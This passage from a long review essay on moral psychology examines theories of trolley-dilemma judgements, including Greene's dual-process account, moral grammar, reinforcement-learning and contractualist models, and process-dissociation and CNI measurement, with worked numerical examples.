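The convenient summary "emotion against reason" leaves out part of Greene's theory. Reasoning can establish that pushing the man would mean four fewer deaths, but it gives no motive for wanting fewer deaths. Following the philosopher David Hume, Cushman and colleagues hold that this motive must also come from feeling, so utilitarian answers have an emotional basis too.

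They rely on a distinction that Greene drew in 2007 between two types of emotion. An alarm-like emotion is felt as an absolute demand. For example, most people are so disgusted by contaminated food that they will not consider eating it at any price. A person can override such an emotion with effort, but cannot easily weigh it against other considerations. A currency-like emotion adds limited weight to one option. Wanting an ice cream on a hot day is a reason to buy one, but a person can weigh it against wanting to stay slim.

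In the footbridge case, the horror of pushing someone is an alarm-like emotion that resists trade-offs. It competes with reasoning that makes trade-offs using a currency-like emotion, concern for the people on the track. Each life adds some weight to that concern, so five outweigh one.

Some later imaging research fits this distinction. Amitai Shenhav and Greene found that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex varied with both the number of lives an action could save and the probability of saving them, as one would expect of a currency. In a second study, activity in the amygdala, which responds to threats such as snakes, varied with how upsetting people said an action was. The ventromedial area was most active when people had to reach an overall verdict.

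If the alarm starts in the amygdala and people need the ventromedial area to weigh it against other considerations, damage to that area may have stopped the alarm from influencing the patients' judgements without removing the alarm itself.

Cushman and colleagues leave open where concern for other people's welfare comes from. People may have a separate, currency-like aversion to harm. Or they may notice that their alarm-like emotions tend to arise when somebody gets hurt, conclude that harm is bad, and then reason that they should minimise it. On the second account, the utilitarian principle grew out of the same intuitions that people have to override to follow it in the footbridge case.

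### Automatic settings and manual mode

Greene's best-known illustration of the theory compares moral thinking to a camera. In *Greene's dual-process moral psychology and the modularity of mind*, Bammel (2024) describes the automatic settings as taking decent pictures quickly in many situations, and manual mode as slower but better in some. A photographer benefits from having both. Greene thinks people likewise benefit from having both emotional responses, which are efficient, and deliberate reasoning, which is flexible.

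Greene adds that manual mode depends on the automatic settings, which can work without it. The camera analogy is weaker here, because a photographer can use a real camera's manual mode on its own. The claim makes more sense alongside the idea of currency-like emotions, because a person must care about outcomes before he can weigh them. Greene also argues that people should use manual mode for unfamiliar moral problems, as part of his defence of utilitarianism.

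Greene has said that "the core difference, in my view, concerns the type of processing", so the analogy is not mainly about speed. He allows that a single computer could run both types, but he thinks that in the brain different systems in different places usually carry them out. Bammel objects that neuroscientists increasingly describe the brain as one interconnected system whose networks change over time. If they are right, there may be differences of degree between moral judgements but no pair of independent processes behind them. Bammel does not try to settle whether they are right.

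In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, Greene (2023) gives up the claim that sacrificial dilemmas set a fast process against a slow one, calling the psychologist Wim De Neys's case against it compelling. He still sees strong evidence, above all from patients with brain damage, that the conflicting emotional and rational responses come from distinct processes and are not just two intuitions. He concludes that dual-process theory gets much right but needs revision.

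This is a substantial concession. If people can think that five lives outweigh one as quickly as they feel horror at pushing someone, researchers cannot use response times to determine which process produced an answer. The case for two processes then depends much more on evidence from a small number of patients, and on agreement about what makes a response "rational" if not slow deliberation.

### Where Greene and Haidt disagree

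Greene and Haidt, who are sometimes presented as rivals, agreed in their 2002 review that emotion and reasoning both matter in moral judgement and that automatic emotional processes tend to dominate. They also agreed that the brain has no specifically moral part, since every area they discussed is active in other tasks too.

Greene also accepts much of what Haidt says about invented reasons. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, Greene describes an experiment in which people chose between items on display and explained their choices by the items' features. The items were identical, and people preferred the ones on the right. Greene suspects that people, including professional philosophers, invent moral explanations in the same way, especially deontological ones.

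Greene and Haidt disagree about how often a person reasoning alone overrides a strong intuition. Haidt thinks this is rare. Their joint review gives reasoning a "restricted but significant role", and cites Greene's experiments as evidence that it can matter in impersonal judgements and in personal ones where reasons and feelings conflict. The crying baby dilemma is the hardest case for Haidt because few intuitions are stronger than the one against smothering one's own child, yet about half of people, very few of whom can be philosophers, approve of doing so in the dilemma.

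Haidt can reply that this is private reflection, the last link in his model. A parent who pictures the soldiers killing everyone in the cellar may feel a second horror stronger than the first. On this view, the approval comes from the stronger intuition, and no calculation is needed to override the weaker one.

Greene's idea of currency-like emotions brings him closer to this position, and by 2023 he was himself raising the possibility of two intuitions. The remaining disagreement is over whether the thought of saving more people is processed differently from the thought of smothering the child. The imaging and patient studies suggest that it is, but they don't show how often such reasoning decides moral questions outside the laboratory. Dilemmas written to set a strong feeling against a strong argument will make it look more common for reasoning to override feeling than it is in ordinary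 life.

### Where the conflicting answers come from

Greene and colleagues started from philosophers' failure to find a simple principle that fits people's trolley judgements. For example, a rule against using a person as a means would forbid turning the trolley in the loop case, but most people approve of turning it. Greene and colleagues concluded that no consistent and readily accessible set of principles captures these intuitions, so they looked for a psychological explanation of why people agree so widely on judgements they find so hard to justify.

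Greene attributes the two answers to different systems. A person who approves of pulling the lever but condemns the push reached the first judgement by calculation and the second through an automatic emotional reaction, rather than by misapplying one principle. Each system may be fairly orderly on its own, because the emotional reaction responds to certain types of harm and the calculation to numbers of lives. The conflict appears when someone looks for a single principle behind both judgements.

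Greene's theory predicts a stable pattern of judgements, because the same features of a dilemma should trigger the same automatic emotional response each time. A person can therefore keep giving the same pair of answers for years. In Haidt's account, the outcome may depend on where the person's attention goes.

In 2001 Greene and colleagues did not claim to have shown whether the pair of judgements is inconsistent. They described their conclusion as "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and said they had not shown any judgement to be right or wrong. Two systems could produce conflicting judgements because one makes an error, or because each responds to something that matters.

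People can sometimes bring the two verdicts into line. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo asked people about their general moral views, such as whether murder is ever permissible for a greater good, and had them judge the switch and footbridge cases. Those with more utilitarian views judged the two cases more alike when they saw them side by side, but not when they judged one after the other. They apparently had a principle that covered both cases but used it only when they saw the cases together.

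## Views that find order in moral intuition

Greene turned to two competing systems because no simple principle seemed to fit people's trolley judgements. John Mikhail, a legal scholar at Georgetown University, thinks that one does, and that people follow it without being able to state it. In the same way, a five-year-old can put words in the right order without being able to say what the grammatical rule is.

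### Moral grammar

Mikhail set out this comparison in *Universal moral grammar* (2007), which takes its concepts and models from Noam Chomsky's linguistics. Marc Hauser, a biologist then at Harvard, defended a similar view. Both hold that people are born with a capacity to analyse acts, much as they analyse sentences. Before people can feel that an act is wrong, they have to work out who did what to whom, and why.

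In Mikhail's account, a listener puts the events of a story in causal order, notes which are harmful, and sorts them into the agent's goal, the means to it, and side effects. The listener then applies unspoken rules to the result. One forbids killing people or touching them without their consent. The doctrine of double effect permits an exception when the harm is only a side effect, the good outweighs it, and no better option exists.

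- In the switch case, the bystander pulls the lever, the trolley turns, and the five live. The trolley also hits the workman, but his death does nothing to save the others. It is a side effect, and five lives outweigh one, so the act is permissible.
- In the footbridge case, the bystander pushes the man, the trolley hits him and stops, and the five live. The assault and the death are both steps on the way to the goal. The exception does not cover means, so the act is forbidden.

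The same rules produce both answers, so the answers are consistent. The account also explains why people are so bad at justifying their verdicts, since they can follow a rule without being aware of it.

In the survey by Awad and colleagues, acceptance dropped a little from the switch case to the loop case, and much further from the loop to the footbridge. Double effect predicts the first drop but cannot explain the second, larger one, because the victim is a means in both the loop and footbridge cases. Defenders of moral grammar therefore add a contact principle, which holds that harming someone by touching him is worse.

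Jean-Tron, Garduño-Espinosa and colleagues (2026), in *Early ethics*, tested both principles at a children's hospital in Mexico City. They gave 75 mothers and their children, aged three to six, milder versions of the dilemmas in which a ball was about to hit five children. Among the mothers, 83 per cent would divert the ball towards one child, 60 per cent would drop a child into its path through a remote-controlled hatch, and 23 per cent would push the child. These answers fit both principles. Among the children, the figures were 65, 55 and 45 per cent. They fell in the same order, but the differences were too small for the researchers to detect either principle.

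If the principles are innate, they might appear by the age of four or five. But 75 young children are too few to rule out a modest effect, and innate capacities can mature late. A bigger problem is that the contact principle seems to be wrong. Greene's experiment with the pole suggests that muscular force matters more than touch. Mikhail and Hauser could add a principle about force, but their grammar would explain less each time they added a rule to fit a new result.

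### Values learned from experience

People may have learned to recoil from pushing. Cushman (2013) explains how, using a distinction from research on learning through reward and punishment.

One way to value an act is to keep a running score of how it has turned out. Researchers call this model-free learning, because the learner needs no model of how the world works. After each attempt, the score moves part of the way towards the latest result:

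$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - V_{\text{old}})$$

Here $V$ is the score, $r$ is the result and $\alpha$ is the speed of learning. Suppose a child pushes a playmate, the tears and scolding that follow count as −10, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The child's score for pushing starts at 0 and falls to −2 after the first push, −3.6 after the second and −4.88 after the third. The child comes to dislike pushing, but the score doesn't record why.

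In model-based learning, a person predicts the possible outcomes of an act, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the results. This takes more effort, but the answer changes as soon as the facts change.

In the footbridge case, the model-based calculation favours pushing because it includes the five people on the track. People learn the model-free score for pushing in childhood, from what happens when they push others. That score doesn't take the five people into account, so pushing can feel wrong even to someone who is certain it would save them. Few people have learned to associate pulling a lever with bad results, so in the switch case they judge by the predicted outcomes.

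Like Greene, Cushman proposes two systems, but both of his assign value, one to acts and the other to outcomes, rather than setting emotion against reason. Both systems are sensible. For example, pushing people off high places is almost always a bad idea, and a stored value for the act means people don't have to work that out every time.

Molly Crockett, who proposed a similar theory in the same year, adds a third, reflexive system that makes people stop thinking ahead when they reach a painful outcome. In the footbridge case, the man's death comes between the push and the rescue, so people may stop before they consider the five survivors. In the switch case, the death is a side effect of diverting the trolley, so it does not keep people from thinking ahead to the rescue.

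The philosophers Peter Railton and Shaun Nichols think people learn more than scores. Railton argues that experience gives people rich models of situations and of each other, so unease about pushing the man may reflect a sound sense of what sort of person could do it. Nichols argues that children infer rules from examples. Adults mostly scold them for doing harm and seldom for failing to prevent it, so a sensible learner will conclude that the rule is about doing harm. If most of the examples involve intended harm, the rule will clearly cover pushing the man but less clearly cover turning the trolley. People could then learn the rules Mikhail describes rather than being born with them.

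Ayars (2016) raises difficulties for Cushman's account in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* People learn to avoid many things, such as touching hot stoves, without thinking them immoral, so a bad score cannot be all there is to moral condemnation. There is also little evidence that people with different histories of reward and punishment judge differently, which is the evidence that would matter most for a learning theory. *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* cites studies in which people came to rely more on whichever strategy, following rules or weighing costs and benefits, had worked better for them before. These studies give the theory some support, but they concern general strategies rather than particular acts like pushing.

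The third difficulty is explaining the role of intention. A stored dislike of pushing should also apply to Greene's runner, who knocks a man off the footbridge on his way to a switch, yet people mind this much less than the deliberate push. Cushman can reply that people also learn to assign a bad score to making someone's death a step in a plan. Ayars objects that the assumptions behind this reply lack support.

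### What the parties would agree to

Cushman, with Levine, Chater and a fourth colleague, also proposes a theory in which rules and calculations serve the same purpose. Contractualism is the philosophical view that right and wrong depend on what the affected people would agree to. In *Resource-rational contractualism* (2024), the four argue that ordinary moral judgement approximates such agreements. "Resource-rational" means that people trade accuracy against time and effort.

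Their usual model of a rational agreement is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of what the parties gain. Suppose two people must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would never agree to it. The product is largest when each gets five tokens, worth $5 and $10 to them. So this theory departs from utilitarianism even when nobody is breaking a rule.

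Real negotiation is slow, and often the other person isn't there. A hungry office worker who finds a colleague's granola bars can imagine what she would say if he asked. Levine and colleagues call this virtual bargaining. Reusing the terms of past agreements takes even less effort. These terms may be rules about acts, such as not taking other people's food, or settled views about how much weight each person's welfare should get. On this view, what psychologists call deontological and utilitarian thinking are two shortcuts to the agreement that negotiation would reach.

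Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, tested virtual bargaining with a story in which a rich stranger offers a man money to damage his neighbour's property, for example by painting the house blue. The man cannot consult the neighbour first. In the first study, 360 people each judged ten kinds of damage. They were more likely to approve when the offer was larger, and less likely when other people said they would demand more compensation for that kind of damage.

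A utilitarian might show the same pattern, so in the second study Hank could do more good with the money. He could accept $1 million to paint the house of Steve, a stranger, and then give the money to charity. Of the 163 participants, 1.8 per cent thought this was the most acceptable choice, while 42.3 per cent said Hank should accept and pay something to Steve alone. Nobody wanted him to pay only Carol, another stranger, whose house somebody else had repainted by mistake. In further studies, more people favoured accepting and sharing the money when they read that the neighbour was a reasonable man who would probably agree.

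Virtual bargaining explains these answers well for only some participants. In the first study, 59.7 per cent rejected every case they saw, and in the second, 41.7 per cent said Hank should turn the stranger away. Levine and colleagues suggest that some of them may also have been bargaining, but gave more weight to the value of keeping rules or imagined an angrier neighbour. That is possible, but strict rule-following is a simpler explanation for the refusals.

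The theory explains less about the trolley cases, which *Resource-rational contractualism* mentions only in passing. It attributes approval of the sacrifice largely to counting lives, and resistance largely to rules about acts. This does not explain why the rule prevails in the footbridge case and the count prevails in the switch case. Imagining a negotiation among the six people in each case does not explain the difference either, because the result is the same in both. If they negotiated knowing their positions, the man on the bridge and the workman on the side track would both refuse to die. If none of them knew which position he would occupy, each would have five chances in six of being among the five, so all should agree to the sacrifice in both cases.

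The difference would have to come from the stored rules. People have good reason to agree to a general ban on pushing each other off bridges, but have had little need for one on diverting trolleys. Levine and colleagues also predict, however, that people will look beyond a rule when the situation is unusual and the stakes are high. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, confirmed the prediction about stakes in two other dilemmas. Yet in the footbridge case, which is very unusual and where the stakes are high, many people still follow the rule.

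The Mexican mothers' answers pose another problem for the theory. In one of their cases, the character can push a child out of the ball's path, hurting her slightly to spare her a severe injury. The child would surely agree to this, but the mothers tended to say that the character should not push her.

Levine and colleagues accept that some judgements fall outside their theory, including disapproval of acts that harm nobody and parents' sense of duty to infants, who have no bargaining power. In a 2026 commentary, *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd adds judgements about animals and people not yet born to these exceptions. Another commentary, *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), disputes that limits on computation alone determine which shortcut people use.

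Lieder, Cheung and Maier point out in *What is Morality for?* that resource-rationality could be combined with other moral theories in the same way. This is the hardest objection to answer. A rule against pushing might be a low-effort substitute for reaching agreement or, equally, for working out what produces the best results. The charity result counts against the best-results explanation for painted houses, but nobody has run the equivalent test for trolleys. Tenenbaum, Goodman and colleagues (2025) have meanwhile proposed the same framework for AI systems.

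### One comparison of values

Dale Cohen, who with Quinlan criticised labelling answers as utilitarian or deontological, thinks moral judgement needs no special mental process. According to the psychological value theory he developed with Minwoo Ahn in 2016, people choose between a nun and a soldier the same way they choose between two snacks, by comparing how much each is worth to them and trying to pick the more valuable one.

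To measure these values, Cohen and colleagues asked American students to rate people and objects against a chimpanzee worth 1,000 points. The ratings vary, and the theory treats the value of a nun, for example, as a spread of numbers because a person's sense of it shifts from moment to moment. Someone choosing between two options in effect keeps sampling their values until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. If the spreads overlap a lot, the person takes longer and more often picks the option they value less.

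*Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* used the American ratings to predict the choices of students elsewhere. In the first experiment, British students read that one person was about to die and that they could save him only by causing another person's death. The two people came from a list of 23, including an orphan, a judge and a terrorist. The model accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in average choices and response times. When the choices were between groups instead of individuals, it accounted for 91 per cent in Britain and 93 per cent in China.

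The Chinese figure depends on the extra assumption that people start out closer to the threshold for doing nothing and so need more evidence to act. Without it, the model accounted for only 32 per cent. These are also fits to averages, and the theory is not meant to predict a particular person's answer on a particular trial.

If values fluctuate in this way, someone can save the judge on Monday and the orphan on Tuesday without having changed his underlying values or held two contradictory principles. The instability in his judgements would come from noise around a single set of values.

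The theory is weak on the trolley problem because this experiment varied who would die but never how. The man on the bridge and the workman on the track should be worth about the same, so their worth is unlikely to explain why people judge the two cases differently. The natural explanation is that wrongly choosing to act seems worse when it means pushing someone, so people start closer to doing nothing. But this doesn't explain why it seems worse. Ricardo Guzmán and colleagues also assume a single weighing, though in their model people can strike a compromise between conflicting values.

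### Telling the accounts apart

Patients with brain damage provide better evidence for deciding between these accounts than more counts of who would pull or push, because each account can explain the usual answers to both cases. Cushman and colleagues argued in 2010 that two processes, but not one, can explain why such damage changes some judgements and spares others. The patients understand the stories, so on Mikhail's view they should analyse the push as everyone else does and condemn it as often. He could reply that the damage affects a later step, but then emotion plays a part in the judgement. Cohen could say that the patients have a weaker bias towards doing nothing, but then they should also be unusually willing to act in cases like the switch, where they answer much as other people do.

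Cushman's theory is harder to separate from Greene's, because Greene has largely adopted it. Greene and Young (2020) treat systems that represent the value of actions and of outcomes as central to moral cognition. It is still unclear how far the alarm people feel at pushing someone depends on their own past. If it does, people who have been rewarded for years for throwing others to the ground, such as judo players, should mind the push less.

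The footbridge case could test contractualism directly. Suppose the large man has often said that he would gladly die to save five strangers, but nobody can ask him in time. If people judge by what he would agree to, approval of pushing him should rise steeply. If an alarm or a stored score drives the refusal, approval should rise much less, because the push is the same. Haidt would predict that a friend's disgust at the push can change someone's verdict even when the friend adds no new facts.

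## Do two processes produce the two kinds of answer?

Greene's original theory makes two predictions that psychologists can test without a brain scanner, and neither has held up well. If people recoil automatically from pushing the man and need effort to overcome this, they should take longer to accept the harm than to refuse it. They should also accept it less often when distracted or in a hurry.

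### How long people take to answer

In 2001 Greene and colleagues found that people took longer to approve of personal violations than to condemn them. McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the response times in 2009, looking at each dilemma separately. They traced the difference to a few dilemmas in which almost nobody approved of the violation, because the harm did so little good. People condemned the violations in these dilemmas very quickly, which lowered the average time for all condemnations.

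An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose people read ten easy dilemmas and ten hard ones. Everyone condemns the action in each easy dilemma, taking four seconds to answer. The hard dilemmas divide people evenly, and either answer takes seven seconds. Approvals then take seven seconds on average and condemnations take five, although approving is no slower than condemning in any single dilemma.

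In his reply, Greene accepted that the original effect was an artefact, and said that his colleague Liane Young had already found the same problem. But he thought his critics had treated two separate claims as one. The first is that two processes produce the answers, and the second is that "personal" harm triggers the emotional process. He could be wrong about the trigger and still be right that there are two processes.

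Greene then asked why utilitarian answers aren't slower if they take more effort. In later data from his laboratory, people who often gave utilitarian answers gave them faster than deontological ones, while people who rarely gave them were slower when they did. He suggested that an additional process speeds up the habitual utilitarians. A simpler explanation is that everyone hesitates before going against their usual leaning. If so, response times do not show which answer takes more effort.

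Burcu Gürçay and Jonathan Baron similarly think that both answers are usually available from the start and that people compare the considerations behind them. According to Quinlan and Cohen, Baron and Gürçay's meta-analysis of response-time studies found no convincing evidence that a slow utilitarian process sometimes overrides a fast deontological one.

### Distracting and hurrying people

Greene relied more on a 2008 experiment that used cognitive load, a second task that takes up people's attention. Students judged difficult personal dilemmas, and in the load condition they also watched a stream of digits and pressed a key whenever a 5 appeared. The extra task slowed their utilitarian answers but not their deontological ones.

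However, the students gave utilitarian answers about as often with the extra task as without it. If people need effortful control to accept the harm, some of the distracted students should have refused to accept it. So the experiment is evidence that distraction interferes with accepting the harm, but not that people need their full attention to reach that answer.

Later experiments gave conflicting results. Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon had people memorise a pattern of dots while judging a dilemma. People were less willing to accept one death to save five when the pattern was harder. When one death would save 500, the difficulty of the pattern made no difference, perhaps because the case for the sacrifice was then obvious. Critics noticed that the number of lives saved changed people's answers only when the pattern was hard, which is odd if distraction is supposed to stop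 people from taking numbers into account.

Gustav Tinghög and colleagues used much larger groups in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016). About 1,100 people answered either under time pressure or after a delay. Those under time pressure gave utilitarian answers 48.6 per cent of the time, and the others 45.3 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from the one Greene predicted. In a separate experiment with 311 people, cognitive load had no significant effect either.

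Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 studies with 14,003 participants, in which researchers distracted people, tired them out, changed how long they had to answer, or encouraged them to rely on either careful thought or intuition. People gave more utilitarian answers when they could reflect more, but the average difference was only 0.06 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12) and just missed statistical significance. With a difference that small, a random person from the more reflective group would be more utilitarian than a random person from the less reflective group about 52 times in 100.

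Greene had recommended using only personal dilemmas for such tests, but the effect was no larger in studies that did so (0.03). There were also signs that small studies with results against the theory had gone unpublished. One standard correction for this changed the overall estimate to −0.02.

A defender of the theory can reply that the manipulations often failed to change how much people reflected. Nearly half of the results came from studies that did not check whether the manipulation had worked. Where researchers checked and reported success, the effect was 0.11 and statistically significant, but not significantly different from the effect in the other results. Rehren answers that if the manipulations did not work, the studies cannot count as evidence for the theory either.

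Rehren's analysis covers which answers people gave, not how long they took, so it does not contradict the slowing that Greene found in 2008. But it makes a large average effect on the answers unlikely.

### First answers and second thoughts

In *The intuitive greater good* (2019), Bago and De Neys asked people to answer each dilemma twice. People gave the first answer quickly, while remembering a pattern of dots, so they had little opportunity to deliberate. They gave the second after thinking the dilemma over.

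Of the final utilitarian answers, which accept the harm, 87.5 per cent had been utilitarian from the start. If people reached these answers by correcting an initial refusal, most would have refused at first. This is the strongest behavioural evidence against the idea that people need slow deliberation to accept the harm, and it helps explain why Greene gave up the contrast between fast and slow processes in 2023.

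The other figures fit Greene's original view better. In about 74 per cent of cases people accepted the harm both times, in 10 per cent they refused both times, in 11 per cent they switched from refusing to accepting, and in the remaining 5 per cent or so they switched from accepting to refusing. So roughly half of the initial refusals became acceptances, while only about one in sixteen of the initial acceptances became refusals. Reflection may therefore have moved some people in the direction Greene predicted. But if people make more mistakes when they hurry, their second answers would also move towards the more popular answer.

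Almost four fifths of the first answers accepted the harm, far more than is usual for the footbridge case. Many of these dilemmas probably didn't cause much alarm, so people had little to override.

In *Can cognitive psychological research on reasoning enhance the discussion around moral judgments?*, Bialek and Terbeck (2016) cite experiments in which people who gave deontological answers were sensitive to the consequences, even under cognitive load. Apparently people can see without much effort that five lives are more than one, and some of them still refuse to cause the harm.

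### Measuring two tendencies

All these studies treat utilitarian and deontological answers as opposites, so that more of one means less of the other. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, use psychopathy to show why this is misleading. People with more psychopathic traits are more willing to sacrifice someone in trolley cases, probably because they care less about causing harm rather than more about saving lives. A yes-or-no answer cannot distinguish these explanations, because a person can say yes out of strong concern for the five or weak concern for the one.

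In 2013 Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied a method called process dissociation to this problem. They added dilemmas in which the harmful act would do more damage than it prevents. An example would be a footbridge case in which the trolley will only bruise the five people. In such dilemmas, concern for the outcome and aversion to causing harm are both reasons to refuse.

The method assumes that concern for the outcome decides a person's answer with probability $U$. When it does not, aversion to causing harm decides the answer with probability $D$. When neither does, the person accepts the harm. This gives two equations:

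$$P(\text{refuse when the harm does more damage}) = U + (1-U)D$$

$$P(\text{refuse when the harm saves more}) = (1-U)D$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $U$. Dividing the second by $1-U$ then gives $D$.

Suppose Alice refuses the harm in 80 per cent of the dilemmas where it does more damage than it prevents, and in 50 per cent of those where it prevents more than it does. Her $U$ is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and her $D$ is 0.50/0.70 = 0.71. Bob also refuses in 50 per cent of the second kind, but in only 55 per cent of the first. His $U$ is 0.05 and his $D$ is 0.50/0.95 = 0.53. Alice and Bob refuse equally often in ordinary sacrificial dilemmas, which are of the second kind, but Bob cares less about both the outcome and the harm.

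Greene's theory predicts that distraction should lower $U$. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) describes an early experiment, with only 56 participants, in which having to memorise a string of characters lowered $U$. Rehren pooled 12 studies of this kind, with 2,577 participants, in which researchers either encouraged or hindered reflection. The average effect on $U$ was 0.11 standard deviations in the predicted direction, but was not statistically significant. Separating the two tendencies therefore helps the theory only slightly.

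### Consequences, norms and inaction

Process dissociation leaves one problem unsolved. In most sacrificial dilemmas, a person must act to accept the harm but can refuse it by doing nothing. Gawronski and Ng imagine a man about to fall from the footbridge into the path of the trolley, where his body would stop it and save the five. A bystander could save him by grabbing his arm. Someone who would neither push the man in the original case nor grab his arm in this one may simply prefer not to act.

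The CNI model, which Gawronski and colleagues introduced in 2017, measures this preference separately. It takes its name from consequences, norms and inaction. Each dilemma has four versions. In one set, a hospital director has a student patient with a contagious virus:

| What the director could do | Would acting do more good than harm? | Does a moral norm favour acting? |
|---|---|---|
| Give her a drug that will kill her but stop a deadly virus from spreading | Yes | No |
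| Give her the same drug to stop a virus that causes stomach cramps | No | No |
| Send her home for treatment that will save her life, at the risk of spreading the virus that causes cramps | Yes | Yes |
| Send her home for the same treatment, at the risk of spreading the deadly virus | No | Yes |

The parameter $C$ is the probability that a person acts when this does more good than harm and otherwise does nothing. $N$ is the probability that, if consequences do not decide the answer, the person does what the norm favours. If neither decides it, $I$ is the probability of doing nothing. The probability of giving the lethal drug to stop the deadly virus is therefore:

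$$P(\text{act}) = C + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$$

If $C$ is 0.3, $N$ is 0.5 and $I$ is 0.6, the person gives the drug 44 per cent of the time. If $I$ rises to 0.8, this falls to 37 per cent. In a traditional experiment the person would seem more deontological than before, although their concern for consequences and norms has not changed.

Gawronski and Ng report that the model has fitted the data adequately in most studies, with participants from four continents. When the same people took the test twice, a month apart, their scores correlated at 0.81 for $C$ and 0.84 for $N$, but only 0.41 for $I$. So people seem to differ fairly consistently in how much weight they give to consequences and norms, while their preference for inaction is less stable or harder to measure.

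*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports a result, stated in its title, that is difficult for Greene. Kara-Yakoubian's (2025) summary of the study, *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, adds that thinking about reasons did not change people's sensitivity to consequences or their preference for inaction. If reflection mainly supports utilitarian answers, it should have made people more sensitive to consequences. Greene and his colleagues can reply that they already accept that people sometimes reason from rules. Asking people for reasons may also just remind them of rules, because rules are easy to cite. But the more often reflection supports norms, the weaker the claim that it favours utilitarian answers.

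### Is the difficult answer always utilitarian?

Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, thinks Greene noticed a real difference but described it wrongly. Approving of the push is both utilitarian and counterintuitive. If it takes more effort than refusing, this may be because going against a strong intuition always takes effort, whatever the conclusion.

To separate whether an answer is utilitarian from whether it is intuitive, researchers need cases where the utilitarian answer is the intuitive one. Kant held that a person must not lie even to prevent a murder. Most people find it obvious that they should lie in that case, so the utilitarian answer is easy and the deontological answer takes effort. Kahane and colleagues compared intuitive and counterintuitive judgements of both kinds in a brain scanner. They reported that brain activity depended on how intuitive a judgement was and looked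 similar for utilitarian and deontological content. In a 2014 experimental reply, Joseph Paxton, Tommaso Bruni and Greene questioned whether the deontological judgements in the study were counterintuitive.

Kahane also thinks that people who approve of the push weigh a duty to save people against a duty not to harm the man, and decide that the first matters more in this case. They surely don't need to deliberate to see that five is more than one. On his account, people can reach a utilitarian answer through deontological reasoning. When researchers let people distinguish between what is permissible and what is required, most of those who accept the push say that it is permissible but not required, whereas a strict utilitarian would say that it is required.

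This fits the surprising finding that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex approve of such harms faster than healthy people do. Greene can explain this too, because someone without the emotional alarm has nothing to override. But on that explanation, the effort comes from overriding the alarm, and the utilitarian calculation may need hardly any. Kahane regards this version of the theory as close to a truism.

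In 2015 Kahane and colleagues argued that utilitarian answers to sacrificial dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern for the greater good. Someone may be willing to sacrifice a stranger but not to give most of their income to strangers, although utilitarianism can demand both. In 2018 they proposed measuring the two attitudes separately, as acceptance of instrumental harm and as impartial beneficence. Capraro and colleagues later reported that encouraging people to rely on intuition reduced their support for instrumental harm but not for impartial beneficence. This is some evidence that reflection is linked to willingness to sacrifice, but not to utilitarian thinking as a whole.

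In a 2018 reply, Conway, Greene and others argued that these answers do reflect concern for the greater good once process dissociation separates this concern from weak aversion to harm. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. If some people accept the harm because they care about the five and others because they care little about the one, the answers taken together could be only weakly related to impartial concern, even though $U$ is related to it.

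### Can answers identify a process?

Quinlan and Cohen doubt that even the newer methods can show which process produced an answer. They argue that process dissociation and the CNI model depend on the same three assumptions as the usual labels: that people reason only in utilitarian or deontological ways, that each way always leads to its own answer, and that nobody makes a mistake. Researchers must still decide in advance which answer counts as utilitarian. In both methods, each answer has a single source, although the CNI model adds inaction as a third possibility. Both also assume that when concern for consequences decides an answer, it always produces the one researchers expect, so a utilitarian's mistake counts as a lack of concern.

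Suppose Alice only compares costs and benefits, but does so imprecisely and accepts a harm only when the benefits seem clearly larger. She could easily refuse 80 per cent of the dilemmas where the harm does more damage than it prevents and 50 per cent of the others. Her caution and mistakes would then give her a $D$ of 0.71 under process dissociation. This would look like evidence of a second process, although she has never consulted a rule against harm.

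The criticism is weaker when the CNI model is used only to describe people's answers. If people act more often when a norm favours acting, with the balance of benefits and harms held fixed, then something related to the norm affects their answers. Mistakes would make this effect harder to detect but would not normally create it. Researchers can therefore still ask whether reflection or brain damage changes people's sensitivity to norms, but they cannot infer from the scores alone that a separate mental process is responsible.

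Quinlan and Cohen prefer to explain both kinds of answer by a single comparison of values, with a bias that makes people more or less ready to act. They apply this to an experiment by Dries Bostyn and colleagues, who told participants that five mice would get a non-lethal electric shock unless the participant pressed a button to shock one other mouse instead. When the mice were in front of them, 16 per cent did not press the button, compared with 34 per cent who said they would not when they only read about the situation. Bostyn and colleagues described this as a difference in how often people made deontological decisions. Quinlan and Cohen think that people may have weighed the mice in the same way in both cases but been readier to act when they could see them.

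Bialek and Terbeck propose a compromise in which people compare the outcomes, and strong emotion changes how much benefit they demand before accepting a harm. Emotion matters as much in this model as in Greene's theory, but it doesn't produce an answer of its own. The model could explain why, in one pilot study of almost 200 people, more than 60 per cent would pull the lever in the trolley case but only one person would kill a patient to give his organs to five others. The number of lives is the same in both cases, but killing the patient is more disturbing, so people would demand a greater benefit to justify it.

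Quinlan and Cohen go too far when they call Greene's theory unfalsifiable, since much of their own article reviews predictions that failed, at least one of which Greene has abandoned. They have a stronger case that the theory never specified how the two processes compete, which makes it easy to adjust after each result. Their alternative is more precise about how people compare values, but it also relies on adjustable biases to explain why pushing someone seems worse than pulling a lever.

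### What is left of the theory

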